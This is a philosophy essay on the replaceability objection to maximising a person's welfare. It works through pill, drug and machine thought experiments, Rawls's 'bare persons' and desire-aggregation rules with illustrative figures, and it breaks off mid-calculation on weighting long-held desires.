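# The replaceability objection to welfare maximisation

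## What is the replaceability objection?

The replaceability objection is an argument in moral philosophy against the idea that doing the best for someone means giving her as much welfare as possible. In the imagined case behind it, a happy woman who loves her family and her work learns of a pill that would end both loves and give her new desires. She would satisfy these so fully that her life as a whole would score higher on every general measure of happiness and satisfaction. She does not want the pill, but somebody gives it to her anyway. If maximising her welfare is the best that anyone can do for her, and the score is her welfare, then she has benefited. Proponents of the objection deny that she has, and conclude that something is wrong either with the measure of welfare or with maximising it.

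### Welfare and its maximisation

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for her. The Happier Lives Institute, in *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), contrasts it with goods such as wealth, which are worth having only as a means to something else. A life can be admirable, or useful to others, and still go badly for the person who lives it. Similarly, the family's grief when the woman stops loving them may matter a great deal morally, but it doesn't affect whether the pill was good for her.

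Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces the usual division to Derek Parfit, who sorted the theories into three families in 1984, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the same three. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and is free of pain. Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for her whether or not she wants them. Social scientists often work with a fourth account, life satisfaction, on which a life goes well if the person living it judges that it is going well as a whole.

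Desire-satisfaction theory matters most for the objection, and *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) explains how it works. On the standard version, a desire is satisfied if the wanted thing happens, whether or not the person feels anything. Stronger desires count for more, and frustrated desires lower the person's welfare. A theorist can assess a whole life by adding up the satisfactions and subtracting the frustrations, which Parfit called a summative theory, or by asking which whole life the person would most like to lead. The two methods can give different results, because someone may prefer a life that contains less satisfaction.

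St. Jules (2024), in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, uses "attitude" for all the ways things can matter to a person: desires, preferences, pleasures, attachments, judgments of value. An attachment is a lasting attitude to a particular person, project or thing that a similar one does not simply replace. A father whose daughter dies may come to love another child, but that does not give him back what he lost. In the replaceability objection, replacement means removing some of a person's attitudes and giving her others that score higher.

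Maximising someone's welfare means working out how much welfare she would have over her life under each option, then choosing the option with the highest total. Applied to a person's own choices, this is close to a view that Dale Dorsey calls Scoreism. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change...*, formulates Scoreism as the view that a person has a reason of self-interest to do something if her welfare score in the outcome would be positive, and that the reason is exactly as strong as the score is high. One can also maximise welfare when choosing on behalf of a child, a patient or a friend.

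Utilitarians extend welfare maximisation to everyone. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, split utilitarianism into three claims: that only welfare makes one state of affairs better than another, that the welfare of different people should be added together, and that actions should be chosen by their consequences. The replaceability objection arises even with one person, so it does not depend on adding welfare across people. It therefore also applies to a doctor or parent who is not a utilitarian but takes the highest welfare score as the guide to what is good for the patient or child.

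### The argument in steps

1. What is best for a person, out of the available options, is whatever gives her the highest welfare over her life.
2. Her welfare is a total made up from her attitudes, and any attitude she comes to have counts towards it, however she came to have it.
3. Replacing some of her attitudes with others can raise that total, even after one subtracts everything she loses by the standards of the old ones.
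4. So replacement can be better for her than being left as she is, although she objects to it and would have gone on objecting if nobody had interfered.
5. But in such a case it is not better for her.

Steps 1, 2 and 3 entail step 4, which contradicts step 5, so at least one of steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 must be false. Proponents of the objection accept step 5 and usually reject step 2.

The most direct reply is to give up step 5. Heathwood does this in a related case, where a pill would change what a woman wants but leave her exactly as well off. He is somewhat inclined to think she should refuse it, but he cannot see how self-interest could favour one of two outcomes that are equally good for her, and he argues that features of the story distort our reaction. By the same reasoning, if the pill raised her score, she would do better to take it. Defenders of moral constraints also give up step 5,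 but they still think giving her the pill is wrong. They can grant that it makes her better off and say it is wrong because nobody may alter another person's mind without her consent, or because people who allow themselves such interventions will usually do harm, by misjudging the case or destroying trust.

Those who want a different theory of welfare reject step 2. Some favour satisfying the desires people already have but are neutral about creating new satisfied desires. Brian Barry gave this answer to a forerunner of the objection in 1989. Others would judge welfare by the person's preferences about her life as a whole, or by an objective list. The list helps less than one might expect because, as Heathwood points out, objective theories often include subjective goods such as desire satisfaction. All these theorists can agree with the objection about the pill, but they differ over how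 to repair the theory.

Dorsey takes the less obvious option and rejects step 1, read as a claim about what a person has reason to do for her own sake. In the equal-score case, he accepts that the woman would be just as well off with the pill, but still thinks that taking it would be imprudent. Heathwood finds this separation of prudence from welfare paradoxical. It also makes it unclear what "self-interest" refers to, since acting in one's self-interest could then mean rejecting what would leave one best off.

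That leaves step 3, which looks safe because it only describes a possible case. One can attack it by denying that lives led with very different sets of attitudes can be compared on a common scale. St. Jules objects that this does not justify the woman's refusal. If the two lives are incomparable, the pill is neither better nor worse for her, and nobody has a reason, for her sake, to keep it from her. Richard Arneson, from whom St. Jules takes the pill example, accepted something like this result. He held that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend. Also, if a person's old and new attitudes share no scale, the attitudes of two different people probably do not either, and much of ethics depends on comparing them.

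A sceptic may accept that the steps conflict but doubt that this matters, because nobody can rewrite a brain so precisely. St. Jules answers that similar rewriting may well become possible with artificial conscious minds. More importantly, a theory of welfare that gives the wrong result in an imagined case may also be wrong about real ones.

### Why a better measure does not help

The replaceability objection sounds similar to another complaint about maximising welfare, which is based on Goodhart's law. This law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people make it their target. Suppose a care home earns a bonus whenever its residents report high life satisfaction. The staff may learn to ask on the day of the summer party, or to coach residents to give high scores. Reported satisfaction then rises without anyone's life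 improving. The problem is that the scores no longer reliably indicate welfare, and the remedy is a better questionnaire or less pressure to raise the scores.

The pill case involves no such problem. The woman reports her feelings accurately, and she is not under an illusion, unlike someone in Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imagined device that feeds its user a convincing dream of a good life. In St. Jules's version, the person's beliefs about the world remain accurate, and the gain appears on all the general measures of subjective well-being at once. Even a perfect instrument, which measured exactly what a summative theory defines as welfare, would register an improvement. Such an instrument would make matters worse, because a maximiser could use it to identify with certainty the people whose attachments were worth replacing.

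The two complaints overlap in one case. Someone who keeps step 5 and rejects step 2 will say that the total was never her welfare, and in that sense was a bad measure. But the mistake is then in the definition, and better data would not reveal it. Sen and Williams help to locate such a mistake by distinguishing the claim that something can be valuable only if somebody desires it from the claim that the strength of the desire determines how valuable it is. A person could accept the first claim about welfare, so that nothing is good for the woman unless she cares about it, and still deny that giving her stronger desires and then satisfying them gives her more of what is good.

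### Rawls and the "bare person"

The forerunner that Barry answered comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, in an essay, "Social unity and primary goods", that he contributed to Sen and Williams's volume. Rawls was not writing about pills. He wanted to know how a society whose citizens have very different aims can compare their situations when it decides what justice requires. His own proposal was to compare shares of what he called primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which people need whatever their aims are. The rival that he set against it was "co-ordinal utilitarianism", a theory he assembled from the work of the economists Kenneth Arrow and Serge-Christophe Kolm, although Arrow himself did not accept it. Its adherents can rank the well-being of different people as higher or lower, but they attach no meaning to the size of the gaps. The ranking comes from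 a single function:

w = u(x, y)

Here w is a person's overall satisfaction. The list x describes her circumstances: her property, rights, liberties and opportunities. The list y describes the person herself, including her abilities, skills, desires, preferences and final ends. Everyone in the imagined society uses the same function u, so everyone agrees about who is better off than whom. Rawls called this ranking a shared highest-order preference.

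The trouble arises because the formula includes desires in y, as one more input. A person can therefore raise w either by improving her circumstances and keeping her desires, or by changing her desires and keeping her circumstances, and nothing in the function favours the first way over the second. If u(x₁, y₁) is greater than u(x₂, y₂), then even the second person must agree that it would be better to be the first, complete with the first person's ends and character. Rawls wrote that people who thought like this would be "ready to consider any new convictions and aims" and would abandon attachments and loyalties whenever that promised them a higher place in the ranking. They would have desires at any given moment but no commitment to them. He called them "bare persons", a name John Bennett had suggested to him.

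Arrow had felt a similar unease about reducing an individual to a list of qualities. Sen and Williams make the point more harshly in their introduction, complaining that for utilitarians, people count as individuals no more than petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption. Rawls believed much the same contrast held between his view and classical utilitarianism. He thought the idea of a bare person made psychological sense only to a hedonist, who can treat every aim as a way to get the same agreeable feeling.

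Readers can easily take this passage to claim more than Rawls did. He said that his considerations did not show utilitarianism to be false or incoherent. His bare persons also take the pill gladly, so nobody overrides their wishes. And Rawls held that citizens' conceptions of the good are incommensurable. If the same were true of one person's conceptions before and after the pill, that would undermine step 3, the claim that her total goes up, and would not support step 5.

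### The objection in its present form

St. Jules takes up a question that Rawls left out, which is whether the change is better for the person who undergoes it. The answer depends on what that person cares about. If she cares more about being well off than about all her particular attachments together, she is a bare person by choice, and St. Jules sees no ground for telling her that she is wrong, because it is her life. The objection concerns the person who does not want the exchange. For her, St. Jules argues, the pill is worse if and because it is worse by the attitudes that she already has or would otherwise have had, and no gain by the standards of the new attitudes, however large, should cancel that loss. The exception is someone who, without the pill, would suffer badly or come to wish that she had taken it, since the attitudes she would have without it favour taking it.

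In support, St. Jules appeals to the Platinum Rule, which says that we should treat others as they would have us treat them. St. Jules argues that the rule favours the woman's wish not to take the pill, even though she would be content afterwards and glad to have been given it. If she is left alone, she is treated as she wants at every moment of her life, because the wishes in favour of the pill never exist. If the pill is forced on her, she is treated against her wishes at least at the time of the act. For the same reason, her refusal is unlike the short-sightedness of someone who will not save for old age, because that person neglects wishes that they are going to have, whereas she neglects only wishes that she will never have unless she takes the pill.

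This explains why the woman has a complaint only if she gets the pill, but it is less clear whether it shows that the pill makes her worse off. A child who is never taught to read music may have no complaint either, yet the lessons, and the new desires that came with them, might have been among the best things in her life. A defender of the objection will answer that the child, unlike the woman, did not refuse. But then the objection relies heavily on the refusal, and a utilitarian can ask whether the refusal is evidence about the woman's welfare or a different kind of reason to leave her alone.

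## Which cases is the objection built on?

Comparing the woman's case with others makes it easier to tell how much depends on her refusal. Philosophers have described several ways of changing what a person wants, and these differ in more than whether the person agrees. In some, she loses nothing she loved. In others, she regrets the change afterwards or ends up with desires that hardly anyone would envy. Any of these features could make it seem that she has not benefited, and the pill case has only some of them.

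### Two versions of the pill

When Arneson described the original pill in 2006, he imagined being offered it himself. As *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* reports the case, he is married to Sam, committed to particular friends and relatives, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would instantly, and at no cost, replace all his present desires with desires for only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He is assured that his lifetime score would go up. His circumstances and opportunities would stay the same, and he is free to refuse.

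These replacement desires make taking the pill look like a bad choice. Anyone who would turn it down can say that mindless work and television are poor things to live for, however completely they satisfy. Arneson can readily say so, because he has defended an objective list on which desire satisfaction is only one entry, as Heathwood (2019) notes in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*. If the list includes close relationships and intellectual work, the friend who swallowed the pill by accident has lost a great deal and gained little except satisfaction, and we would have reason to be sad. Arneson's remark about this friend, read by itself, sounds like a verdict that the pill is neutral, which would conflict with such a list. The remark does follow if the two lives are incomparable, and St. Jules quotes it in that connection, so it is safer to read it as a claim about what incomparability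 implies than as Arneson's own conclusion about the pill.

In St. Jules's version, contempt for the new desires cannot explain the verdict. The pill leaves Arneson with a single passion, to know more about the world. He reads science obsessively and happily, lives modestly on savings or on work that leaves most of the day free, and abandons Sam, his friends and family, philosophy and mountain biking. Many people would admire such a life. His beliefs are accurate throughout, so nobody can dismiss his happiness as a sham. Unlike a patient whom a drug lifts out of despair, he would also have had a very satisfying life without the pill. The argument does not depend on which passion the pill gives him, and St. Jules would say the same if it made Arneson start a new family in another country or watch paint dry.

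The grief of the people he abandons might affect a reader's judgment about him, so St. Jules suggests several ways to keep it out of the example. One is to give them pills too, so that they stop caring about him and are happier as a result. This removes the grief, but it also brings out what troubled Rawls, because everyone in the story is now replaceable to everyone else.

After the pill, Arneson would not want his old life back, and a utilitarian may cite this as testimony from someone who has lived both lives. St. Jules answers with a second pill that reverses the first. Arneson goes back to Sam, philosophy and mountain biking, remembers everything, and may well conclude that the first pill was a mistake. His approval therefore depends on which pill he took last, so it is weak evidence about which life was better for him. His regret after the second pill is weak evidence for the same reason,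 because that pill restores the attitudes that made him refuse in the first place. The regret can cancel the approval, but it doesn't prove that the refusal was right.

In both versions the pill works immediately, which can be a distraction. A reader may suspect that the person who wakes up without any of Arneson's loves is no longer Arneson, in which case nobody has benefited him. Heathwood avoids this problem in a 2020 chapter on Parfit, with a case he calls the Brand-New Life. An eccentric billionaire offers to move you permanently to a city that does not appeal to you, with friends you have no wish to meet and a career that does not interest you. A "complacency pill" will gradually make you want all of it, while your longing for your old life fades. Your old life was fine, with its ups and downs, but the new one would satisfy far more of the desires you have while living it. Because the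 change is gradual, you survive it even if personal identity depends on psychological connections over time.

Heathwood, a leading defender of desire-satisfaction theory, accepts that he would be better off in the new life his case describes. He also says that he would not choose it and that refusing does not seem irrational, though he leaves open what would make the refusal rational. So the reluctance is not limited to opponents of the theory. Heathwood and St. Jules both feel it, but they disagree about whether it is evidence that the new life would be worse for the person.

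### Parfit's addictive drug

Two decades before Arneson's pill, Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, described a change that takes nothing away. He tells a reader who accepts a summative theory that he is about to make the reader's life go better by injecting an addictive drug. From then on, the reader will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if an hour passes without the drug. The reader has an ample supply, so this never happens. The injection gives no pleasure either, and the reader spends the rest of each day as before.

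You would rather not be an addict, and you will always regret having become one. You dislike the thought of the addiction, and carrying the drug around is a nuisance, but Parfit supposes that these attitudes are much weaker than the desire you have every morning. If, for illustration, the morning desire counts for ten and the regret for one, each day adds nine to your total. A summative theorist must then say that the injection benefited you, and that the benefit grows the longer you live. Parfit finds this implausible. You feel no better than before, so the whole benefit would have to consist in wanting something and getting it.

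The drug leaves your attachments, work and friendships intact, so it isolates the value of an added desire. This case isn't a problem for hedonists, because on their view nothing in your life has improved. The pill is a problem for them, since it increases pleasure along with everything else.

Parfit considers ignoring any desire that the person would prefer not to have, but rejects this repair. Someone in great pain has a very strong desire not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have the desire, since without it the state would not be painful. If such desires did not count, great pain could not be bad for anyone. He instead appeals to preferences about one's life as a whole, or about some part of it taken as a whole, which count against the addiction both before and after the injection. This remedy relies on the addict's regret, but nobody regrets taking St. Jules's pill while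 under its influence, so the remedy does not extend to the pill without further argument.

Heathwood doubts that the drug case is possible. It requires someone who strongly desires an injection, knows that it is happening and still wants it while it happens, yet feels no pleasure. On Parfit's own account, an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it, so the injection would have to be pleasant. Heathwood also objects to the word "addiction", which a standard psychology textbook defines by significant distress or harm, because Parfit has excluded both. If the injection is pleasant and the person is not addicted, the drug resembles a harmless food that a friend introduces you to and that you come to crave, such as coffee in the morning.

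The wish not to be addicted remains. Heathwood compares it to the aversion to innocent pleasures that a severe religious upbringing may leave. It would be best to lose the aversion. Failing that, one should enjoy the pleasure and put up with the weaker frustration.

In his 2019 paper, Heathwood responds to a reader who insists that the injection gives no pleasure by distinguishing two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever he is disposed to try to get. In the attraction sense, he wants something only if it genuinely appeals to him and he looks forward to it with some enthusiasm. Heathwood borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who describes longing for a country walk after a morning's work but going, with a sinking heart, to comfort a depressed acquaintance instead. He wanted the visit most in the behavioural sense, because he chose it, but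 did not want it at all in the attraction sense.

For Heathwood, satisfying a desire adds to a person's welfare only if the person is genuinely attracted to what he desires. Parfit's addict may take his injection without enthusiasm, like a man imagined by Warren Quinn whose peculiar mental state disposes him to turn on every radio he sees. If so, the theory implies that satisfying the desire does not benefit him. If the injection truly appeals to him, Heathwood accepts that the drug makes him better off and sees nothing strange in saying so.

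The argument is a good defence against this particular case. It also fits with the other paper, since Heathwood thinks that the connection between desire and pleasure holds for attraction and not for mere behavioural desire. A reader who finds the benefit absurd is probably picturing a compulsion, and it will seem much less absurd if she pictures a craving for something that really appeals to the addict. Heathwood did not devise the distinction for addicts alone. It also explains why a smoker who spends a month resisting cigarettes has a bad month, although at every moment he does what he has the strongest behavioural desire to do. A drawback is that a being that pursued its goals with no enthusiasm at all would gain nothing by reaching them. Heathwood accepts this, and compares such a being to Deep Blue, the computer that played chess without any stake in winning.

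The religious comparison is less convincing. It relies on the fact that most readers think a person would be better without an aversion to innocent pleasures, and Heathwood calls the addict's wish "intuitively irrational". But someone who grew up with an alcoholic parent may care a great deal about not depending on any substance, even a harmless one. Her wish is not a leftover from a bad upbringing in the same way. A summative theorist can still insist that the stronger desires outweigh it, but the comparison doesn't make that more acceptable in her case.

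None of these replies answers St. Jules's pill case. The new Arneson is wholeheartedly attracted to science, so a theorist who counts only genuine attractions will count the gain in full. The case also includes plenty of pleasure and uses no loaded label. The comparison with food misses an important difference, because people who come to love coffee do not usually stop loving their families.

### New desires with nothing lost

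In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. One of his examples is simpler than Parfit's. Somebody paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red. Fehige describes no change in her other desires and nothing that makes her regret the new one. He asks, "Have we really done her a favour?", and expects the answer to be no.

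A story by Fred Feldman has the same structure without the pill. Lois is showing some children round a museum when she hears a visitor remark how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, and so comes to desire not to be eaten by one. Heathwood points out that her day now contains one more satisfied desire than if she had overheard nothing. The desire is even strong in the behavioural sense, since she would pay more to satisfy it than almost any other. Yet she is surely no better off. Heathwood argues that the desire is not the kind that counts towards her welfare, because she knows she is in no danger and cannot feel anything about it.

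He could say the same about Kate if her wish is equally cold. But suppose she lives near the Opera House and the sight of the red tree delights her every morning. The pill then looks more like an odd present, and it is no longer obvious that she hasn't benefited. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, contrasts the examples of Kate and Parfit's addict with Heathwood's observation that we do seem to benefit a friend by introducing her to a hobby or a dish that she comes to love. Readers may judge Kate's wish worthless because she gets no enjoyment from it and it has no connection with the rest of her life. The new Arneson, by contrast, enjoys science, and his love of it is connected with the rest of his life.

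Even if Fehige is right about Kate, her case supports only part of St. Jules's claim. It suggests that creating a desire and satisfying it adds nothing to a person's welfare. To conclude that Arneson is worse off, one also has to show that losing his old attachments is bad for him. Kate's case doesn't support that, because she has lost no attachments. If desires that have disappeared can no longer be frustrated, someone could agree with Fehige about Kate and still hold that the pill leaves Arneson exactly as well off as he was.

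Internalists about welfare hold that nothing can be good for a person unless she would care about it under suitable conditions. Connie Rosati's "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996) addresses the problem that this requirement seems easy to meet, since one could simply make her care. In a passage that Dietz quotes, Rosati imagines a woman who undergoes hypnosis, religious indoctrination or surgery by a mad neurosurgeon, and who comes to care about all sorts of things she would not otherwise have cared about. Rosati holds that these things may be just as alien to the woman as things she is incapable of caring about, because what is good for someone should suit her, whereas this woman "has been made to fit them".

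Rosati leaves open whether the woman is happier afterwards and what she has lost. The example concerns only the direction of the adjustment, which Dietz explains by comparing desires with beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit our desires. It would be perverse to pursue true beliefs by changing the world to match what one already believed, and acquiring desires because the world already satisfies them may be a similar kind of cheating. But the idea does not require a desire-based theory. Dietz cites David Sobel's observation that perfectionists, who hold that a person's good lies in fulfilling her nature, can also say that her good must fit the person she already is.

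One might object that Rosati's examples persuade mainly because all three methods are sinister. A reader may recoil from the surgeon without having any view about welfare. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) discusses a much milder case, in which late-night advertising makes a viewer want a vacuum-powered haircutting device. Usually the desire is gone by the time the device arrives. Heathwood's theory then implies that the viewer does not benefit, because it requires him to want the device while he has it. If he is still pleased with the device, Heathwood says that he is better off, and that an objectionable origin is not enough to make a desire defective.

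That seems right about the haircutting device, but the viewer still has all his other attitudes and can use them to decide whether the new desire is worth keeping. Rosati's surgeon might leave the woman with no attitudes of her own to judge by. If so, how much he changes matters more than how he does it, and Rosati's example is close to St. Jules's pill. If the surgeon gave her one new hobby and changed nothing else, we might condemn him and still admit that she had gained something.

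### Machines for experiences and machines for desires

Nozick's experience machine (1974) leaves the person's desires and attachments unchanged. She believes that she is climbing mountains with her friends, but she is connected to a device and her friends are elsewhere. Philosophers commonly judge that this would not be good for her. A hedonist has trouble explaining why, since the person has all the pleasure of a wonderful life. A desire theorist can easily explain it, because the person wants to climb a mountain and is not climbing one.

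*The Desire Machine*, a paper on PhilArchive, describes a machine that makes your desires match the world, whereas the experience machine makes a simulated world match your desires. Minor neurosurgery makes you desire everything that actually happens. You then leave the machine and go on living in the real world, with true beliefs and no frustrations. Hedonism and desire-satisfaction theory both imply that you should enter the machine, and the paper argues that both are mistaken. "Should" here concerns only what is good for you, not how widespread use of the machine would affect society.

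Desire theorists who use Nozick's case against hedonists need a different explanation if they want to say that the pill has not benefited Arneson, because he really does learn about the world after taking it.

The paper's machine example comes from an argument about how to judge a change of desire. Suppose you can acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking. If you should judge the change by the desires you will have afterwards, woodworking is better, because you are far more likely to get what you want. But if desires that are easier to satisfy are better to have, the best are those that are already satisfied. Judging the change by your existing desires avoids this result but creates another problem. You are less likely to bring something about once you stop wanting it, so your existing desires will count against almost any change, including those that turn a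 child into an adult.

*The Desire Machine* gives several reasons to doubt that a change in a person's desires is reasonable when it makes them more coherent. People revise their beliefs in response to observation, and it is unclear what would play that role for desires. An adult's desires are not a more coherent version of those she had at five, yet growing up was no mistake. Someone who wants nothing has a perfectly coherent set of desires. Even if coherence showed that you ought not to enter the machine, your welfare would still be higher inside, so the prudent choice would not be the one that maximises your welfare, as can happen on Dorsey's view.

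The author prefers to say that desires can be more or less fitting, just as fear is fitting when its object is dangerous. Satisfying a desire contributes more to welfare the more desirable its object is, and the same object can be desirable for one individual and not for another. Dog food, for example, is desirable for a dog but not for its owner. People who leave the machine approve of every injustice in the world and never start a project, so satisfying most of their desires adds little to their welfare.

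This plausibly explains what has gone wrong with them, and it would also cover Arneson's original pill, with its sermons and television. It applies much less to St. Jules's version, because curiosity about the world is about as fitting as a desire can be. Like the first pill, the desire machine gives people a reason to pity the person she becomes, so their verdict on it may have little to do with replacement. She does lose attachments, though nobody has to leave home. A woman who welcomes everything that happens would also welcome her husband's departure, so she could hardly be attached to him in particular.

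The table compares the cases, with "open" where the story does not settle the matter.

| Case | Consent | Deception | Loss of attachments | Later endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill, original version | Offered; he may refuse | Open | Yes | Open |
| Pill, St. Jules's version | Refused, then forced | No | Yes | Yes, unless a second pill reverses it |
| Brand-New Life | Offered; you may refuse | No | Yes, gradually | Yes |
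| Addictive drug | Unwelcome | No | No | No; lasting regret |
| Kate's red tree | Open | No | No | Open |
| Hypnosis or brain surgery | No | Open | Open | She cares about the new things |
| Desire machine | Your own choice | No | In effect | Yes, of everything |
| Experience machine | Your own choice | Yes | No, but their objects are out of reach | Yes, while deceived |

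## Which theories of welfare say that the replacement is better for the person?

Whether the pill raises a person's welfare depends on how a theory treats desires that she gains or loses, and many statements of desire-satisfaction theory leave that open. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, points out that debates about the theory often rely on one weak principle: other things being equal, it is better for someone to have a given desire satisfied than frustrated. This principle compares only outcomes in which the person has the desire. The pill removes some desires and creates others, and the principle doesn't settle whether she benefits from either change. To settle that, a desire theorist needs a further rule for deriving a single level of welfare from a person's many desires.

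### The example in figures

Some invented figures help to compare the rules. Suppose the woman loves her family and her work, and the desires that are part of these attachments have a total strength of 100 over her life. When she learns of the pill, desires worth 35 have already been satisfied, and the other 65 concern the years ahead. If nobody interferes, 55 of those 65 will be satisfied and 10 will be frustrated. Her life will then contain 90 of satisfaction and 10 of frustration, a balance of +80.

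If she gets the pill, she abandons her family and her work, and her remaining old desires, with a total strength of 65, are all frustrated. Her old desires then contribute 35 minus 65, or −30. But the pill also gives her new desires with a total strength of 150, all of which are satisfied. Her total is +120, which is 40 more than without the pill, so a summative theory favours the pill.

This calculation already favours the old attachments, because it counts everything she gives up as a full frustration even though she no longer minds after the pill. Some desire theorists would not count that loss at all. Heathwood describes a man who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but finds as the day approaches that he has come to hate the idea. It seems better for him to stay on the ground, however long and strongly he once wanted to jump. The case suggests that a desire counts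 only while the person has it. If so, erasing the woman's desires frustrates nothing, so the 65 is no longer subtracted and her total with the pill rises to 185. The new desires would then need a strength of only a little over 45 to make the pill worthwhile, compared with 110 on the original count.

A milder rule excludes a past desire only if it was conditional on its own persistence, meaning that the person wanted the thing only if he would still want it when the time came. Heathwood's skydiver presumably wanted to jump on that condition. People's desires about what happens to their remains after death are not usually conditional in this way, and neither is the woman's desire for her marriage to last. If it were, she would have little reason to fear the pill. The milder rule therefore includes the 65 in the sum, but the total is still 40 higher with the pill.

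### Pleasure and life satisfaction

A hedonist doesn't need these figures, because the woman gets more pleasure over her life as the case is described, and later pleasure can outweigh any distress she feels when somebody forces the pill on her. In *michaelstjules's shortform*, a series of forum notes, St. Jules complains that hedonism ignores what our emotions are about. The woman's delight is about her daughter, but a hedonist counts only the amount of delight, so an equal amount of delight in a scientific paper would do as well.

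Hedonists can reply that people get the most pleasure by caring about others for their own sake, so hedonism gives the woman a reason to be a devoted mother and not to keep checking how much she enjoys it. This is a good reason to have attachments of some kind, but not to keep her current ones if different ones would please her more.

The life-satisfaction theory looks more promising because it relies on the woman's own judgment of her life. Suppose she would rate her life 8 out of 10 every year without the pill and 9 every year with it. If her welfare is the average of her ratings, the pill is better for her. But if she were asked to rate both lives before taking it, she might give the life with the pill a 3. She is no more mistaken about the facts when she later rates that life 9, so we would need a reason beyond the idea of life satisfaction to prefer her earlier rating.

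### Four rules for adding up desires

Hemmerich sets out four rules that a desire theorist might adopt. Let D be the strength of a desire and S the degree to which it is satisfied, from 0 to 1. The results below are for the woman's whole life and leave out aversions.

| Rule | Formula | No pill | Pill, if erased desires still count | Pill, if erased desires drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | ΣD·S | 90 | 185 | 185 |
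| Differentialism | ΣD·S − ΣD·(1 − S) | 80 | 120 | 185 |
| Proportionalism | ΣD·S ÷ ΣD | 0.90 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Anti-frustrationism | −ΣD·(1 − S) | −10 | −65 | 0 |

Differentialism is the summative theory used above. Totalists add up satisfied desires and ignore frustrated ones. Proportionalists ask what share of a person's desires is satisfied. If erased desires still count, they reject the pill, because the share is 185 out of 250 with the pill and 90 out of 100 without it. They favour replacement once the new desires have a combined strength of more than 550, over five times that of all her old ones.

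If erased desires no longer count, the woman is better off with the pill under every rule in the table. Hemmerich's formulas measure welfare at a moment and include only the desires the person has at that moment, so a proportionalist who used them would give the woman a perfect score as soon as the pill had worked and her new desires were satisfied. Hemmerich illustrates the problem with Anna, who is so depressed that her only remaining desire is to lie in bed all day, which she does. Under the proportional rule, she is as well off as anyone could be.

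A proportionalist can avoid this verdict by continuing to count the desires that Anna has lost. That would also restore the woman's 0.74. But everything that people wanted as children and then outgrew will then lower their welfare as adults, unless the theorist makes an exception for desires that were conditional on their own persistence.

Under anti-frustrationism, satisfied desires add nothing to welfare. If erased desires still count, it is the only one of the four rules that rejects the pill no matter how strong the new desires are. Hemmerich finds it implausible for other reasons. One is that it implies that a prisoner should take a pill that removes her wish for freedom rather than attempt an escape that would probably succeed.

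### Desires that come true as soon as they exist

Hemmerich calls the other three rules "proliferationist", because on all of them a person usually gains by acquiring new satisfied desires, and objects that such desires can be far too easy to acquire. A desire is trivially satisfied if it is already satisfied when the person forms it. Gertrude turns 80 and then forms the desire to live past 70. She wants this for its own sake, as many people want a long life, but feels no gratitude or gladness about it. Then she forms the desire to live past 65, then 60, then 55. On a totalist or differentialist count, she becomes better off each time. Hemmerich thinks this is absurd, and adds that, on such a count, someone with no interest in mathematics would benefit from starting to want 396 and 575 to add up to 971.

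These desires are hard to exclude. Requiring a desire to survive full information doesn't exclude Gertrude's, since she already knows how old she is. Counting only desires about one's own life doesn't exclude hers either. A theory could rule out trivially satisfied desires, but Hemmerich compares two versions of a woman called Dorothy, who forms a strong desire to live past 50 either one second before her fiftieth birthday or exactly on it. The rule would imply that she benefits only if she forms the desire a second early, which is hard to believe.

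Heathwood's requirement of genuine attraction is a better defence than Hemmerich allows. Hemmerich answers it with a personal example. A friend at school mentioned Euler's identity, e^(iπ) + 1 = 0, and Hemmerich at once wanted it to be true because it was beautiful. This attraction was genuine, so the desire counts. But the example includes a pleasure that Gertrude's case excludes. Hemmerich admits that finding out that the identity held was a good moment, and denies only that welfare rose earlier, when the desire first appeared. A theorist who requires both attraction and awareness could accept this. Such a theorist would find it much harder to dismiss the case of someone who took lasting delight in mathematics, and there seems little reason to dismiss it.

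For replacement, the argument mainly shows how easily the 150 could be reached. If trivially satisfied desires count, the woman would not need a laboratory or a library, because a pill that made her care intensely about arithmetic would be enough. Excluding such desires would rule out this case but not St. Jules's, in which the new passion leads to years of reading and learning, and its satisfactions are no more trivial than those of a marriage.

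### Giving lasting desires more weight

Perhaps the theory goes wrong by giving a new desire as much weight as a long-held one. Mariqueo-Russell argues in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* that desires should count for more the longer people hold them. The paper criticises a simple theory on which the benefit of satisfying a desire depends on how strong the desire is when it is satisfied. On the day an author finishes a book she has worked on for years, her desire to finish it may be weaker than an enraged driver's desire to shout at another motorist. The simple theory then implies that the driver benefits more from shouting than the author does from finishing the book.

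Mariqueo-Russell suggests that a desire's effect on welfare should depend on its average strength over the time the person has it, and should increase with the length of that time. One way to do this is to multiply strength by duration. But each additional year should add less than the one before, and eventually perhaps nothing, because otherwise a faint wish held for decades would outweigh almost everything else.

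The proposal deals well with the driver, which is what Mariqueo-Russell designed it for. It is less effective against a permanent pill. Suppose the woman has had her attachments for 20 years when she gets the pill and has 40 years left to live. If every year counts equally, one can, crudely, multiply each balance by the years for which she has the desires:

- without the pill: 80 × 60 = 4,800
- with the pill: (−30 × 20) + (150 × 40) = 5,400

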